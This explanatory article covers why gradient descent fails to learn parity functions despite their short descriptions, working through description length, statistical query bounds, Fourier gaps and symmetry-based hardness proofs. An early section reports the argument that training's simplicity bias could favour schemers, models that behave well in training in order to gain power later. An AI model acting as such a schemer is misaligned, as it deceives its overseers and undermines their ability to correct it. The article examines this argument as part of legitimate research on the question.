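# Functions with short programs that neural networks fail to learn

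## What does it mean for a function to have a short description, and for a network to learn it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, that turns an input, such as a photograph or a string of bits, into an output, such as a label. Training sets the weights from examples, which are inputs paired with the outputs they should produce. Some functions are easy to learn this way and others are very hard, including a surprising number that a programmer could write in a line or two.

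Parity is the usual example. The parity of a set of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, and Python can compute it in one line, `sum(x[i] for i in S) % 2`, where `S` lists the positions to include. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) picked ten positions at random out of 100, labeled 100,000 random bit strings by this rule, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 75 million weights on them. The network got 99.8% of its training labels right but only 50.7% on new strings, where random guessing would average 50%.

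Even a fairly small network can memorize a long arbitrary list. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label and found that a network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted every label. Yet a much larger network can still fail to learn a rule that fits on one line.

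This matters for an argument about AI risk. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger leans toward the view that training finds the simplest model that fits the data. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith takes simplicity here to mean the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the weights. If training favors short code, and the models whose goals take the least code to specify include schemers (models that behave well in training as a means to gain power later), then training favors schemers.

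### Description length

The standard measure of how much code something needs is its Kolmogorov complexity, or description length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object and then halts, and they extend the definition to functions. For a function f that takes n bits and returns one bit, it comes to this:

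K(f) = the length of the shortest program p such that p(x) = f(x) for every n-bit input x.

Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) cautions that this constant may be large.

No program can compute K in general, but we can bound it. Writing a program for a function gives an upper bound, and comparing the number of functions with the much smaller number of short programs gives a lower bound. These bounds are enough to estimate K for the functions discussed here. We use n = 100 as an example.

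A program for parity over all 100 bits needs a fixed piece of code plus the number 100, which takes about seven bits to state. A hidden parity is computed over a subset of the positions that is drawn at random and not revealed to the learner. Its program usually needs about 100 bits beyond the fixed code to record whether each position counts, though a few subsets, such as the first fifty positions, have shorter descriptions. In a 10-sparse parity, exactly ten positions count. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so specifying them takes about 44 bits.

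A typical function of 100 input bits has no pattern, so a program for it has to store the output for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 10³⁰ bits. Grünwald and Vitányi's counting argument makes "typical" precise. Fewer than 2ᵐ programs are shorter than m bits, so among all strings of a given length, less than one in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself. A function's full table of outputs is such a string, so fewer than one function in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than its table. Every function anyone has written down, including parities and image classifiers, belongs to a tiny minority. The difference between 44 and 100 bits is negligible compared with the difference between 100 and 10³⁰ bits, and a change of programming language could outweigh it.

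Description length also ignores how long the program runs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that description length therefore assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a short, fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The string has a short description, the program and the seed. But a network in training can run only efficient computations, and they prove that for an observer with this limit, the string contains almost as much unpredictability as its length allows and almost no structure to learn.

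### What a network can express and what training finds

Training by gradient descent starts from an initialization, usually a random setting of the weights. A number called the loss measures how badly the network does on the examples. At each step the procedure computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all of them a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − (step size) × (slope of the loss at the old weights).

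In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. SGD never compares programs or measures their length, so any bias toward short programs would have to arise indirectly.

Someone who says that a network "can" or "can't" do parity may mean whether the function is expressible (some setting of the weights computes it), whether training finds such a setting, or whether the trained network is correct on new inputs. *Theory IIIb* (2018) divides the theory of deep learning the same way, into representation power, optimization and generalization.

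For a 10-sparse parity, expressibility is no obstacle. Let s be the number of ones among the ten chosen bits, and let r(z) stand for the larger of z and 0, which is the operation that an ordinary hidden unit of a network performs. Then the sum

1 − 2r(s) + 4r(s − 1) − 4r(s − 2) + 4r(s − 3) − … + 4r(s − 9)

zigzags between +1 and −1 as s goes from 0 to 10, and equals +1 exactly when s is even. So a network with ten hidden units computes the function, provided that each unit puts weight 1 on the ten relevant inputs and weight 0 on the other ninety. Nobody needs 75 million weights for that.

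However, a network can also express functions besides the rule that fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m examples with d inputs each. For 100,000 strings of 100 bits, that is 200,100 weights, a small fraction of the number in Singhal and colleagues' transformer. At least one setting of the transformer's weights computes the parity, but others act as a lookup table for the sample and give arbitrary answers elsewhere. Gradient descent found a setting of the second kind. It succeeded in reducing the training error almost to zero but did not learn the parity function.

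This is why a low training error is weak evidence about what a network has learned. The same transformer did hardly better when the strings had 20 bits instead of 100. There are only about a million such strings, so 100,000 examples cover nearly a tenth of them, but the transformer fitted its training set perfectly and still got only 53.9% on the test.

### Parities as building blocks

Parities are easier to handle if we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. The parity over a set S of positions is then the product of the bits at those positions, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The parity over the empty set is the constant 1.

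Any two different parities are uncorrelated when all inputs are equally likely. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short proof. In the product of the parity over S and the parity over T, any position in both sets contributes a square, which is 1 because each input bit is +1 or −1. The product is therefore the parity over the positions in exactly one of the two sets. For instance, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃. If S and T differ, at least one position remains, and flipping that bit flips the sign of the product. The product is then +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. This means that two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, however much their sets overlap, so a guess that gets nine of the ten positions right predicts the labels no better than a guess that gets none.

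There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, and a function of n bits is a list of 2ⁿ outputs. Since the parities are uncorrelated, they act like perpendicular axes for the space of such lists, so every function has a unique expression as a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. The weight on each parity is its correlation with the function, which is the average of their product over all inputs. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero weight.

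O'Donnell's example is the majority of three bits, which returns whichever value occurs at least twice:

majority(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For the input (+1, +1, −1), the terms are ½ + ½ − ½ + ½, which sum to +1. The last term gives the majority degree 3. The parity x₁x₂x₃ also has degree 3, but its expansion has only one term. Someone who knows only x₁ can guess the majority correctly three times out of four, but knowing x₁, or even both x₁ and x₂, doesn't help them guess the parity. A 10-sparse parity has degree 10, and someone who knows nine of its ten bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the output.

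### Few examples, long search

Even so, a modest sample contains enough information for a learner with unlimited running time to recover a short program. The learner would list all programs in order of length, run each one on the training inputs, and keep the first that gets every label right. Each run would have a time limit, so that a program stuck in a loop counts as a failure.

To see why a small sample is enough, let H be the set of candidates, and suppose that the true function is among them. Take a bad candidate, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To push this below a tolerated failure probability δ, it suffices that

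m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Short programs need few examples because the number of examples needed depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, and the logarithm of the number of programs of a given length is proportional to that length.

For the 10-sparse parity on 100 bits, H has 1.73 × 10¹³ members and ln|H| is about 30.5. With 99% confidence (δ = 0.01, so ln(1/δ) is about 4.6) and at most 1% error (ε = 0.01), the bound is 35.1 / 0.01, or about 3,500 examples. Far fewer are needed, because a wrong parity disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs rather than just 1%. Each example therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so 51 examples are enough to identify the true subset with 99% confidence, and the transformer had roughly two thousand times as many.

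The figure of 3,500 assumes that the learner already knows it is looking for a parity over ten bits. For a search through all programs, the bound must also count the rest of the code. Singhal and colleagues calculate this bound for a compact implementation of the rule, measuring its length in ASCII characters. At a far stricter confidence level, their bound guarantees 94.7% accuracy from 10,000 examples and 99.5% from 100,000, the sample size at which their transformer reached 50.7%.

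The procedure needs few examples but a lot of time. Each additional bit of program length adds about 70 examples to the requirement (again at 1% error) and doubles the number of programs to try. Singhal and colleagues point out that with 128 possible characters, there are about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters. The one-line parity program quoted earlier has 24 characters, not counting the list of positions in `S`, and there are about 4 × 10⁵⁰ strings of that length. Restricting the search to parities shortens it, but it can still be slow. At a million candidates per second, trying all the 10-sparse parities on 100 bits would take about 200 days. If the hidden parity can be of any size, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to try, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion candidates per second.

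### Description length against learnability

Learnability differs from description length. It is how much data and computation a given training procedure needs to predict a function well on new inputs, and it depends on the function, the data and the learner. Parity shows how much the learner matters. With bits written as zeros and ones, every labeled example is a linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) whose 100 unknowns indicate which positions count. Given slightly more than 100 examples, eliminating the unknowns one by one finds the subset in a fraction of a second. Singhal and colleagues report that a language model found this method when they asked it for a program to explain data from a 10-sparse parity. So in what follows, "hard to learn" means hard for a randomly initialized network trained by gradient descent on labeled examples.

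A function with a short description can be easy or hard to learn, and so can one with a long description. Majority over 100 bits has a short program and is easy to learn, because each bit is weakly correlated with the answer and gradient descent can use that correlation. In a weighted vote, each bit adds its own arbitrary weight to a total, and the output depends on whether the total is positive. This function needs a much longer description, because the program has to store all the weights. It is still easy to learn, since a single unit can express it and each example pushes the weights in a useful direction. If a function's outputs are chosen by coin flips, no learner can predict the ones it hasn't seen, because the outputs it has seen carry no information about the rest. The bit counts below leave out the fixed code that each program needs.

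| | Easy to learn | Hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Majority of 100 bits (about 7 bits) | 10-sparse parity on 100 bits (about 44 bits) |
| **Long description** | Weighted vote over 100 bits with arbitrary 32-bit weights (about 3,200 bits) | Coin-flip function of 100 bits (about 2¹⁰⁰ bits) |

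## Why does gradient descent fail to find a hidden parity?

As noted above, algebra finds a hidden parity easily: with bits written as zeros and ones, every labeled example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Here is a case with four bits, where s₁ is 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
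| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and last equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, the first gives s₁ = 1, and the third gives s₄ = 1. The hidden subset consists of positions 1, 3 and 4.

This is Gaussian elimination, and it takes about n³ steps. It needs n independent equations, and random examples are sometimes redundant, so a few extra help. With n + 10 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below one in a thousand. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) puts the requirement at n plus a term of order log n.

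### How little of the gradient depends on the answer

Gradient descent computes slopes for each example and averages them, rather than combining equations. We can calculate how much that average depends on the hidden subset.

Go back to writing bits as +1 and −1. Let f(x) be the network's output, h(x) the true label, and the loss the average of ½(f(x) − h(x))². Pick one weight, and let g(x) be the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight changes. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is

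average of (f(x) − h(x)) g(x) = average of f(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

The first term on the right does not depend on the hidden subset, so only the second term carries information about the target. That term is the correlation between g and the hidden parity, which is one Fourier coefficient of g.

No function can correlate strongly with many parities at once. Since parities act like perpendicular axes, Pythagoras's theorem applies, and the squares of the 2ⁿ coefficients of g add up to the average of g(x)². (The majority of three bits has coefficients ½, ½, ½, −½ and four zeros, whose squares add up to 1.) So if the hidden subset is random, the expected square of the informative term is the average of g(x)² divided by 2ⁿ. Now add this up over all the weights. The list of all the slopes is called the gradient, and if G² bounds the average squared length of the list of derivatives g,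 then

variance of the gradient across hidden parities ≤ G² / 2ⁿ.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this bound for the squared loss and a family of classification losses. It holds for any architecture at any fixed setting of the weights. Making the network deeper or wider can change G but not the 2ⁿ.

For n = 30, the typical size of the signal is G divided by the square root of 2³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ G. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over m examples, which gives a sampling error of about G/√m. That error shrinks to the size of the signal only when m reaches 2³⁰, about a billion examples. Gaussian elimination would need about 40 examples. For n = 100, gradient descent would need about 10³⁰ examples.

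The bound is an average over subsets, so it allows exceptions. The loss slopes steeply toward a particular parity when the weights already come close to computing it, but a random initialization almost never starts there. From nearly anywhere else, the first step is almost the same for every hidden subset. The second step therefore starts from almost the same weights, and the same argument applies. Gradient descent fails here because the average loss is nearly flat, which is different from the more familiar problem of getting stuck in a bad local minimum.

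Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this by drawing a random subset of the d positions and training a network with one hidden layer of 10d ordinary units, more than enough to express any parity of d bits. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h(x)f(x)), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. As d grew, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. That fits the calculation, which gives about a million examples at d = 20 and a billion at d = 30.

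### Statistical queries

The flat-gradient argument is a special case of an older one. In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which a learner submits queries to an oracle instead of receiving individual examples. A query is a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and the oracle returns some number within a tolerance τ of the query's true average. For example, the learner might submit the query x₁y, whose average is the correlation of the first bit with the label.

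Such a learner gets little information about a hidden parity from each query. Because y is +1 or −1, any query has the form a(x) + y·b(x), with b between −1 and 1. Its true average is the average of a plus the Fourier coefficient of b at the hidden subset. The squares of those coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can be larger than τ in absolute value. For all other subsets, the oracle may return the average of a, which tells the learner only that the hidden subset isn't one of those 1/τ². *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the same intuition. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, one query rules out at most a million of the 10³⁰ subsets, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries.

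Gaussian elimination escapes this bound because it uses exact relations between individual examples, which averaging destroys. Gradient descent looks like a statistical query learner because each slope it computes is an average over the data. However, Kearns's oracle can return the worst errors its tolerance allows, while the errors in real training come from sampling and rounding. Whether the lower bound applies to actual training therefore depends on what a theorem assumes about noise, precision and batch size (the number of examples averaged at each step).

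The formal result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite also assumes an unhelpful oracle, which can add any error much smaller than machine precision to each gradient. Under this assumption, the number of steps must be exponential.

Abbe and Sandon replace the adversary with random noise. They measure a collection of possible targets by its cross-predictability: draw two targets F and F′ independently, square their correlation, and average over the draws,

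CP = average over F, F′ of (average over x of F(x)F′(x))².

If there is only one possible target, CP is 1. For hidden parities over n bits, two draws coincide with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise have zero correlation, so CP is 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose that each step averages m fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Then Abbe and Sandon prove that

accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^¼,

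where J is the total length of the gradient steps (step size times gradient length, summed over training) when the same network trains on random labels. J doesn't depend on the target at all. The idea of the proof is that the noise drowns the small difference between training on a hidden parity and training on coin flips, and nobody can learn to predict coin flips.

The result is sharper for parities. Suppose a network of polynomial size, with any initialization, is trained on the full average gradient for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. The step size and the individual slopes are capped at 2^(n/10), and the added noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10). For all sufficiently large n, the network's accuracy then stays below ½ + 2^(−n/10). The noise can be so small that Gaussian elimination would round it away if it were in the labels. However, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰ at n = 1,000 but only 1,024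 at n = 100, so the theorem rules out very little at the sizes that people test.

The batch size m matters even more. With m = 1, the term 1/m is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. This isn't just a weakness of the proof, because Abbe and Sandon show that SGD on single examples can learn parities if someone designs the network and its starting weights for the purpose. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how SGD's power depends on m and on ρ, the precision to which the computer rounds the slopes. If mρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitably built network can imitate any learner that works from examples. If m is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD is no stronger than a statistical query learner. With ten bits of precision (ρ ≈ 0.001) and n = 100, the first condition covers batches of up to 127 examples and the second only batches of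 more than several million. The statistical query theorem therefore doesn't cover most ordinary training, although the networks that exploit this are specially built and not ordinarily trained.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove lower bounds for plain SGD, with no added noise, on close relatives of parity. Their target is sin(u·x), where u is a hidden direction of length √d and the inputs x are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. On strings of +1 and −1, functions of this kind can compute parities. Their result covers two-layer networks trained on one example at a time, using a loss that rewards correlation with the target and a step size of at most 1/d. For large d, if the network isn't enormous, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps with high probability. This holds even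 if the hidden units compute sines, so that a single unit could express the target exactly.

The proof treats training as a random walk. Each example moves a unit's weights along that example's input, and as long as the true gradient is tiny, these moves point in almost random directions. In d dimensions, a random walk is very unlikely to line up with one hidden direction. But this theorem, too, is about very large d. It covers only about 22,000 steps at d = 1,000, compared with 10¹³ at d = 27,000.

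Abbe and Sandon believe, but do not prove, that plain SGD starting from ordinary random weights fails to learn hidden parities themselves. They expect the random initialization to have the same effect as the added noise. This seems reasonable given the variance bound and the experiments.

### Sparse parities cost about nᵏ

For a k-sparse parity, the number of candidate subsets falls from 2ⁿ to "n choose k", which grows like nᵏ when k is fixed. By the same counting argument, a learner making T queries with tolerance τ needs T/τ² to be at least of order nᵏ, even if k is given in advance. That is still large for k = 10 but manageable for k = 3. However, a network with no built-in preference for sparse functions might do much worse, because it makes no use of the fact that k is small.

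Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that networks come surprisingly close to the bound. They tried inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits and parities over k = 2, 3 and 4 of those bits, with fifteen network configurations, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, and several losses and initializations. For at least one of four step sizes, every combination reached 100% test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but less robustly, and they needed batches of at least 16. On these small problems, the number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

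Their results fit together with the failures:

| Hidden parity | Candidate subsets | Bits to specify one | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 30 bits | 27,405 | 15 | Barak and colleagues reach 100% accuracy |
| Any subset of 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 30 | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see no progress |
| 10 of 100 bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | Singhal and colleagues get 50.7% from 100,000 examples |

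Within this family, functions with longer descriptions are harder to learn. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and roughly doubles the computation needed, so learning scales as badly as searching through programs one by one. The weighted vote from the previous section takes thousands of bits to describe, but the computation needed to learn it does not double with each bit.

### Progress that the loss curve doesn't show

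In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this pattern comes from SGD searching at random until it finds the answer. A random search through the weights should take time exponential in n, regardless of k. It should also occasionally succeed early, but they saw no early success in a million runs. And runs that shared an initialization but received different examples finished at similar times, which would be odd if chance during training decided the outcome.

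Their alternative again starts from the Fourier coefficients. Take a single hidden unit with all its weights equal to 1, and use a loss that rewards correlation with the label. Up to sign, the slope for weight i is then the average of h(x)·xᵢ over all inputs, counting the product as zero unless the input's bits have a positive sum. If i is one of the k relevant positions, xᵢ cancels the same factor in h(x), so the product is a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise it is a parity of k + 1 bits. The slopes therefore measure how strongly the condition "the sum is positive", which is a majority vote, correlates with each of these parities. For even k, majority correlates more strongly with the parities of k − 1 bits, by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1).

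For a 4-sparse parity on 31 bits, the formula gives slopes of about 0.0025 on the four relevant weights and 0.0003 on the other 27, so the relevant weights move nine times as fast in the first step. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. The gap hardly affects accuracy at first, because a network that has only begun to weight the relevant bits more heavily still can't predict their parity.

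The gap also shows why larger k is hopeless. On a single example, each of these slopes is −1, 0 or +1, so it takes about 80,000 examples for the sampling error to shrink to 0.0025. For a 10-sparse parity on 101 bits, the same formula gives slopes of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on the relevant weights, and the corresponding number of examples is 2 × 10¹⁴. Singhal and colleagues' transformer had 100,000. (This is a calculation for one unit at the start of training and not for a transformer, but there's a lot of room between those numbers.)

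SGD can gather this evidence over many steps, because a small consistent drift adds up while much of the noise cancels. To see why success then comes suddenly, Barak and colleagues analyzed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each over its own block of inputs with one relevant bit. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so the weights grow faster as they get larger. For k ≥ 3 and large n, they prove that in an idealized training process with infinitely small steps, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before success. In ordinary networks, they found that the weights' distance from initialization grew steadily while the error stayed flat, in a way that distinguished learning a parity from training on noise.

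Barak and colleagues' theorem for standard two-layer networks requires batches of order nᵏ and initial weights of exactly +1 or −1, but their experiments also worked with Gaussian weights and a batch size of one. The exponent in the observed number of steps grew for larger n, so extrapolating from 30 bits may underestimate the steps needed for 1,000.

They also found that the number of distinct examples can be much smaller than nᵏ if SGD goes over the same ones many times, with a penalty on large weights. So nᵏ mainly measures the amount of computation. A network trained this way first memorizes its training set while staying near chance on new inputs, and only much later starts to get new inputs right, a pattern known as grokking. A run that has reached zero training error but fails on the test may therefore still succeed with more training.

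### Can better training beat nᵏ?

Better algorithms have closed most of the gap between what theorems guarantee and the lower bound, but the bound itself hasn't changed. Barak and colleagues' theorem uses on the order of n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. It uses sign SGD, which moves weights downhill by a fixed amount but leaves a weight unchanged if its slope is below a threshold, so that weights on irrelevant bits don't pick up noise. The number of units in the network is exponential in k but independent of n. Each example supplies n slopes per unit, so the total is of order nᵏ, which matches the statistical query bound. The network's designer has to know k in advance, because the hidden units raise their input to the k-th power.

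For more ordinary networks, the limit is partly a conjecture. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarizes the research on fully connected networks of bounded width and depth whose initial weights favor no direction. Researchers conjecture that these networks need on the order of n^(k−1) steps on fresh examples, and at least order n. They have proofs under particular assumptions, such as noise added to the exact average gradient.

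Width is another resource, and it can substitute for examples. A network with a few units can express a sparse parity if the relevant bits are known, but *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that finding those bits by training can take more width. The paper measures a network's effective width, which is the number of different features its hidden units compute, so near-copies of a unit add nothing. Its learners receive gradients with a bounded error and can't change the hidden layer when every slope they receive is zero. If the effective width is too small for the precision of the gradients, this may happen for several different targets, and training then never starts.

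For networks that start with nonnegative weights, and for fixed k, they find that the critical point satisfies

effective width × number of examples ≈ n^(k−1),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, if more examples improve the precision of the gradient in the usual way. For a 3-sparse parity on 100 bits the product is around 10,000, so ten times as many different features would let the network manage with a tenth of the examples. This gives large networks an advantage in searching that has nothing to do with what they can express. But with k = 10 the product is around 10¹⁸, and no realistic network or dataset gets anywhere near it.

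Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity easily only when every label is correct. If a small random fraction of the labels are wrong, adding equations together also adds their errors, and the method fails. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reports that SGD still learns small sparse parities when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, and its appendix notes that several cryptographic schemes rely on noisy sparse parities being hard for any algorithm. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm solves noisy sparse parities in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. So when labels are noisy, gradient descent's running time of roughly nᵏ is close to the best known.

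## Is a single fixed parity also hard, and does the choice of network matter?

The bounds for hidden parities are averages over many possible targets. They show that gradient descent fails on most targets but leave open whether it fails on any particular one. Description length, however, is a property of a particular function, and the parity with the shortest program is the full parity, over all n bits. There is only one full parity for each n, so an average over targets doesn't establish how hard it is to learn. A statistical query learner designed for this target needs no queries, because it can output the full parity directly.

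The same trick works for networks because, as Abbe and Sandon point out, a designer who knows the target can set the weights to compute it before training starts. So a claim that one fixed function is hard to learn is meaningful only if it specifies the network, its starting weights and the training method.

### SGD can run any efficient algorithm on a network built for it

Requiring that the starting weights not depend on the target would not rule out the specially built networks mentioned earlier, which learn hidden parities. More generally, Abbe and Sandon prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, learns a class of functions from examples, then SGD on a suitable network of polynomial size learns it about as well.

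The network is essentially a computer. Some parts carry out the algorithm's computations and are designed so that SGD doesn't change their weights. Other parts serve as memory, where SGD changes specific weights in a controlled way. A correct prediction produces no weight change, so the network would store nothing from that example. The general construction solves this problem with extra random bits. For parities, using only the examples labeled 1 is enough.

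This version takes one example per step. For larger batches, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues show how to recover a single example from the averages if the slopes are precise enough. In a batch of 64, the fraction of examples with some property is a multiple of 1/64, so rounding a precise average to the nearest multiple gives the exact count. The procedure counts how many examples start with a given string of bits. If several do, it adds a bit to the string and tries again on a new batch. Once exactly one example matches, the procedure reads that example's remaining bits from the averages.

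Ordinary networks, by contrast, start from independent random weights, and no part is assigned a role before training. The rest of this section is about ordinary networks.

### Symmetry turns one function into many

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) derives hardness results for single functions from the symmetry of ordinary training. Take a fully connected network whose first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution. If we shuffle the input positions the same way for every example, training goes as before, with the weights shuffled to match. The network therefore learns the parity over the first fifty of 100 bits exactly as well as it learns an average parity over fifty bits. There are about 10²⁹ of those, so the bounds for hidden parities apply. A typical one takes about 96 bits to specify, while the first fifty positions take only a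 few, but the shorter description doesn't make the parity easier for this kind of network to learn.

If the weights are also symmetric around zero, as Gaussian weights are, flipping the signs of some inputs makes no difference to training either. This makes some very simple functions hard. With bits written as zeros and ones, one of Abbe and Boix-Adserà's examples is

`(0, 1, 0, -1)[sum(x) % 4]`

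which returns 0 if the number of ones is even, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on the remainder after division by 4. Shuffling doesn't change this function, but flipping an unknown set of inputs gives 2ⁿ versions of it. No single function correlates well with more than a few of them. Let C be the highest average squared correlation that any one function (scaled so that its average square is 1) can have with the versions. Here C is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to every weight at each step, they prove that

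chance of beating the trivial loss by more than ε ≤ ηR√(TC) / (2τ) + C/ε,

where the trivial loss is the squared loss from always answering 0, T is the number of steps, η is the step size, R is a cap on the length of the network's gradient, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise.

This bound is useful at realistic sizes. For n = 100, √C is at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. With a million steps and ηR 1,000 times τ, the chance of even slight progress is below one in a billion. So there is at least one fixed one-line function that ordinary fully connected networks of any depth provably fail to learn, as long as the gradients are a little noisy.

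Abbe and Boix-Adserà also have a result for SGD without added gradient noise, though it depends on a cryptographic assumption. The target is the sum of n inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. Suppose someone secretly flips b of the inputs. Let a be the number of −1s in the original input, and c the number of those at flipped positions. The flipped input then has a + b − 2c entries equal to −1, so its sum is

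n − 2a − 2b + 4c.

Modulo 8, the last term is 0 if c is even and 4 if c is odd. So if we know a and b, we can work out the parity of the input over the flipped positions from the sum. Because of the symmetry, a network that learns the original function can also learn the flipped version, and therefore a hidden parity. If hidden parities are as hard to learn from noisy labels as cryptographers assume, then SGD on fully connected networks with independent symmetric weights can't learn the sum modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time.

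### The full parity from Gaussian weights

Neither symmetry helps prove that the full parity is hard, because shuffling the inputs leaves it unchanged and flipping them changes at most its overall sign. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that SGD had failed to learn it from Gaussian weights in experiments, but they leave proving this as an open problem.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a single fixed parity is also hard to learn in one simple setting. The target is any fixed parity over k of the n bits, including k = n. The network has one hidden layer of M ordinary units, and k + 1 units are enough to express the parity exactly. The loss is minus the average product of the output and the label, so it is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for a network that computes the parity. The starting weights are Gaussian with standard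 deviation σ. Each training step follows the exact average gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every weight.

Suppose that n ≥ 30 and that k is at least 72 ln(6Mnσ) and at least 72 ln(5Mnσ²(T + 1)). Then after T steps,

|loss| < e^(−k/18)

with probability at least 1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) · e^(−k/18). To make real progress, the number of steps (or some other quantity, such as the width) has to be exponential in k.

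As before, the slopes for a hidden unit's weights depend on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the unit's weighted sum w·x + b is positive. Shoshani and Shamir's main lemma leaves out b. It shows that for Gaussian w, the squared correlation between the parity and the condition w·x > 0 averages less than 6e^(−k/4). This condition is a weighted majority vote, and the random weights make its correlation with the parity much smaller than that of an unweighted vote. On 101 bits, the correlation between an unweighted majority vote and the full parity has size 0.08, while the lemma puts the typical correlation with random Gaussian weights below 0.00002.

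The proof starts by writing the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs, x and y. The quantity averaged is the product of the parity of x, the parity of y, and the probability that a random w gives both inputs a positive sum. That probability depends only on the angle between x and y, so it can be expanded in powers of x·y/n. A term with a power below k involves fewer than k input positions at a time, so at least one bit of the parity is left unmatched and the term averages to zero. Only the kth and higher powers remain, and they are tiny because x·y/n is usually close to zero.

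So the gradient is tiny for nearly all settings of the weights. The rest of the proof shows that training behaves almost like a random walk driven by the added noise, and that this walk is very unlikely to reach one of the rare settings where the gradient is large.

The constants are large, however. Take the full parity with n + 1 hidden units, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps. The theorem then applies only from about 1,680 bits. With smaller starting weights, σ = 1/√n, it applies from about 1,120 bits, where it keeps the loss within 10⁻²⁷ of zero. Making σ tiny lowers the threshold further, but for 1,000 steps the stated probability is empty below 125 bits whatever σ is. In practice the trouble starts much earlier, at around 30 bits in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiment with random parities. (The condition n ≥ 30 in the theorem is a technical requirement of the proof and has nothing to do with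 that experiment.)

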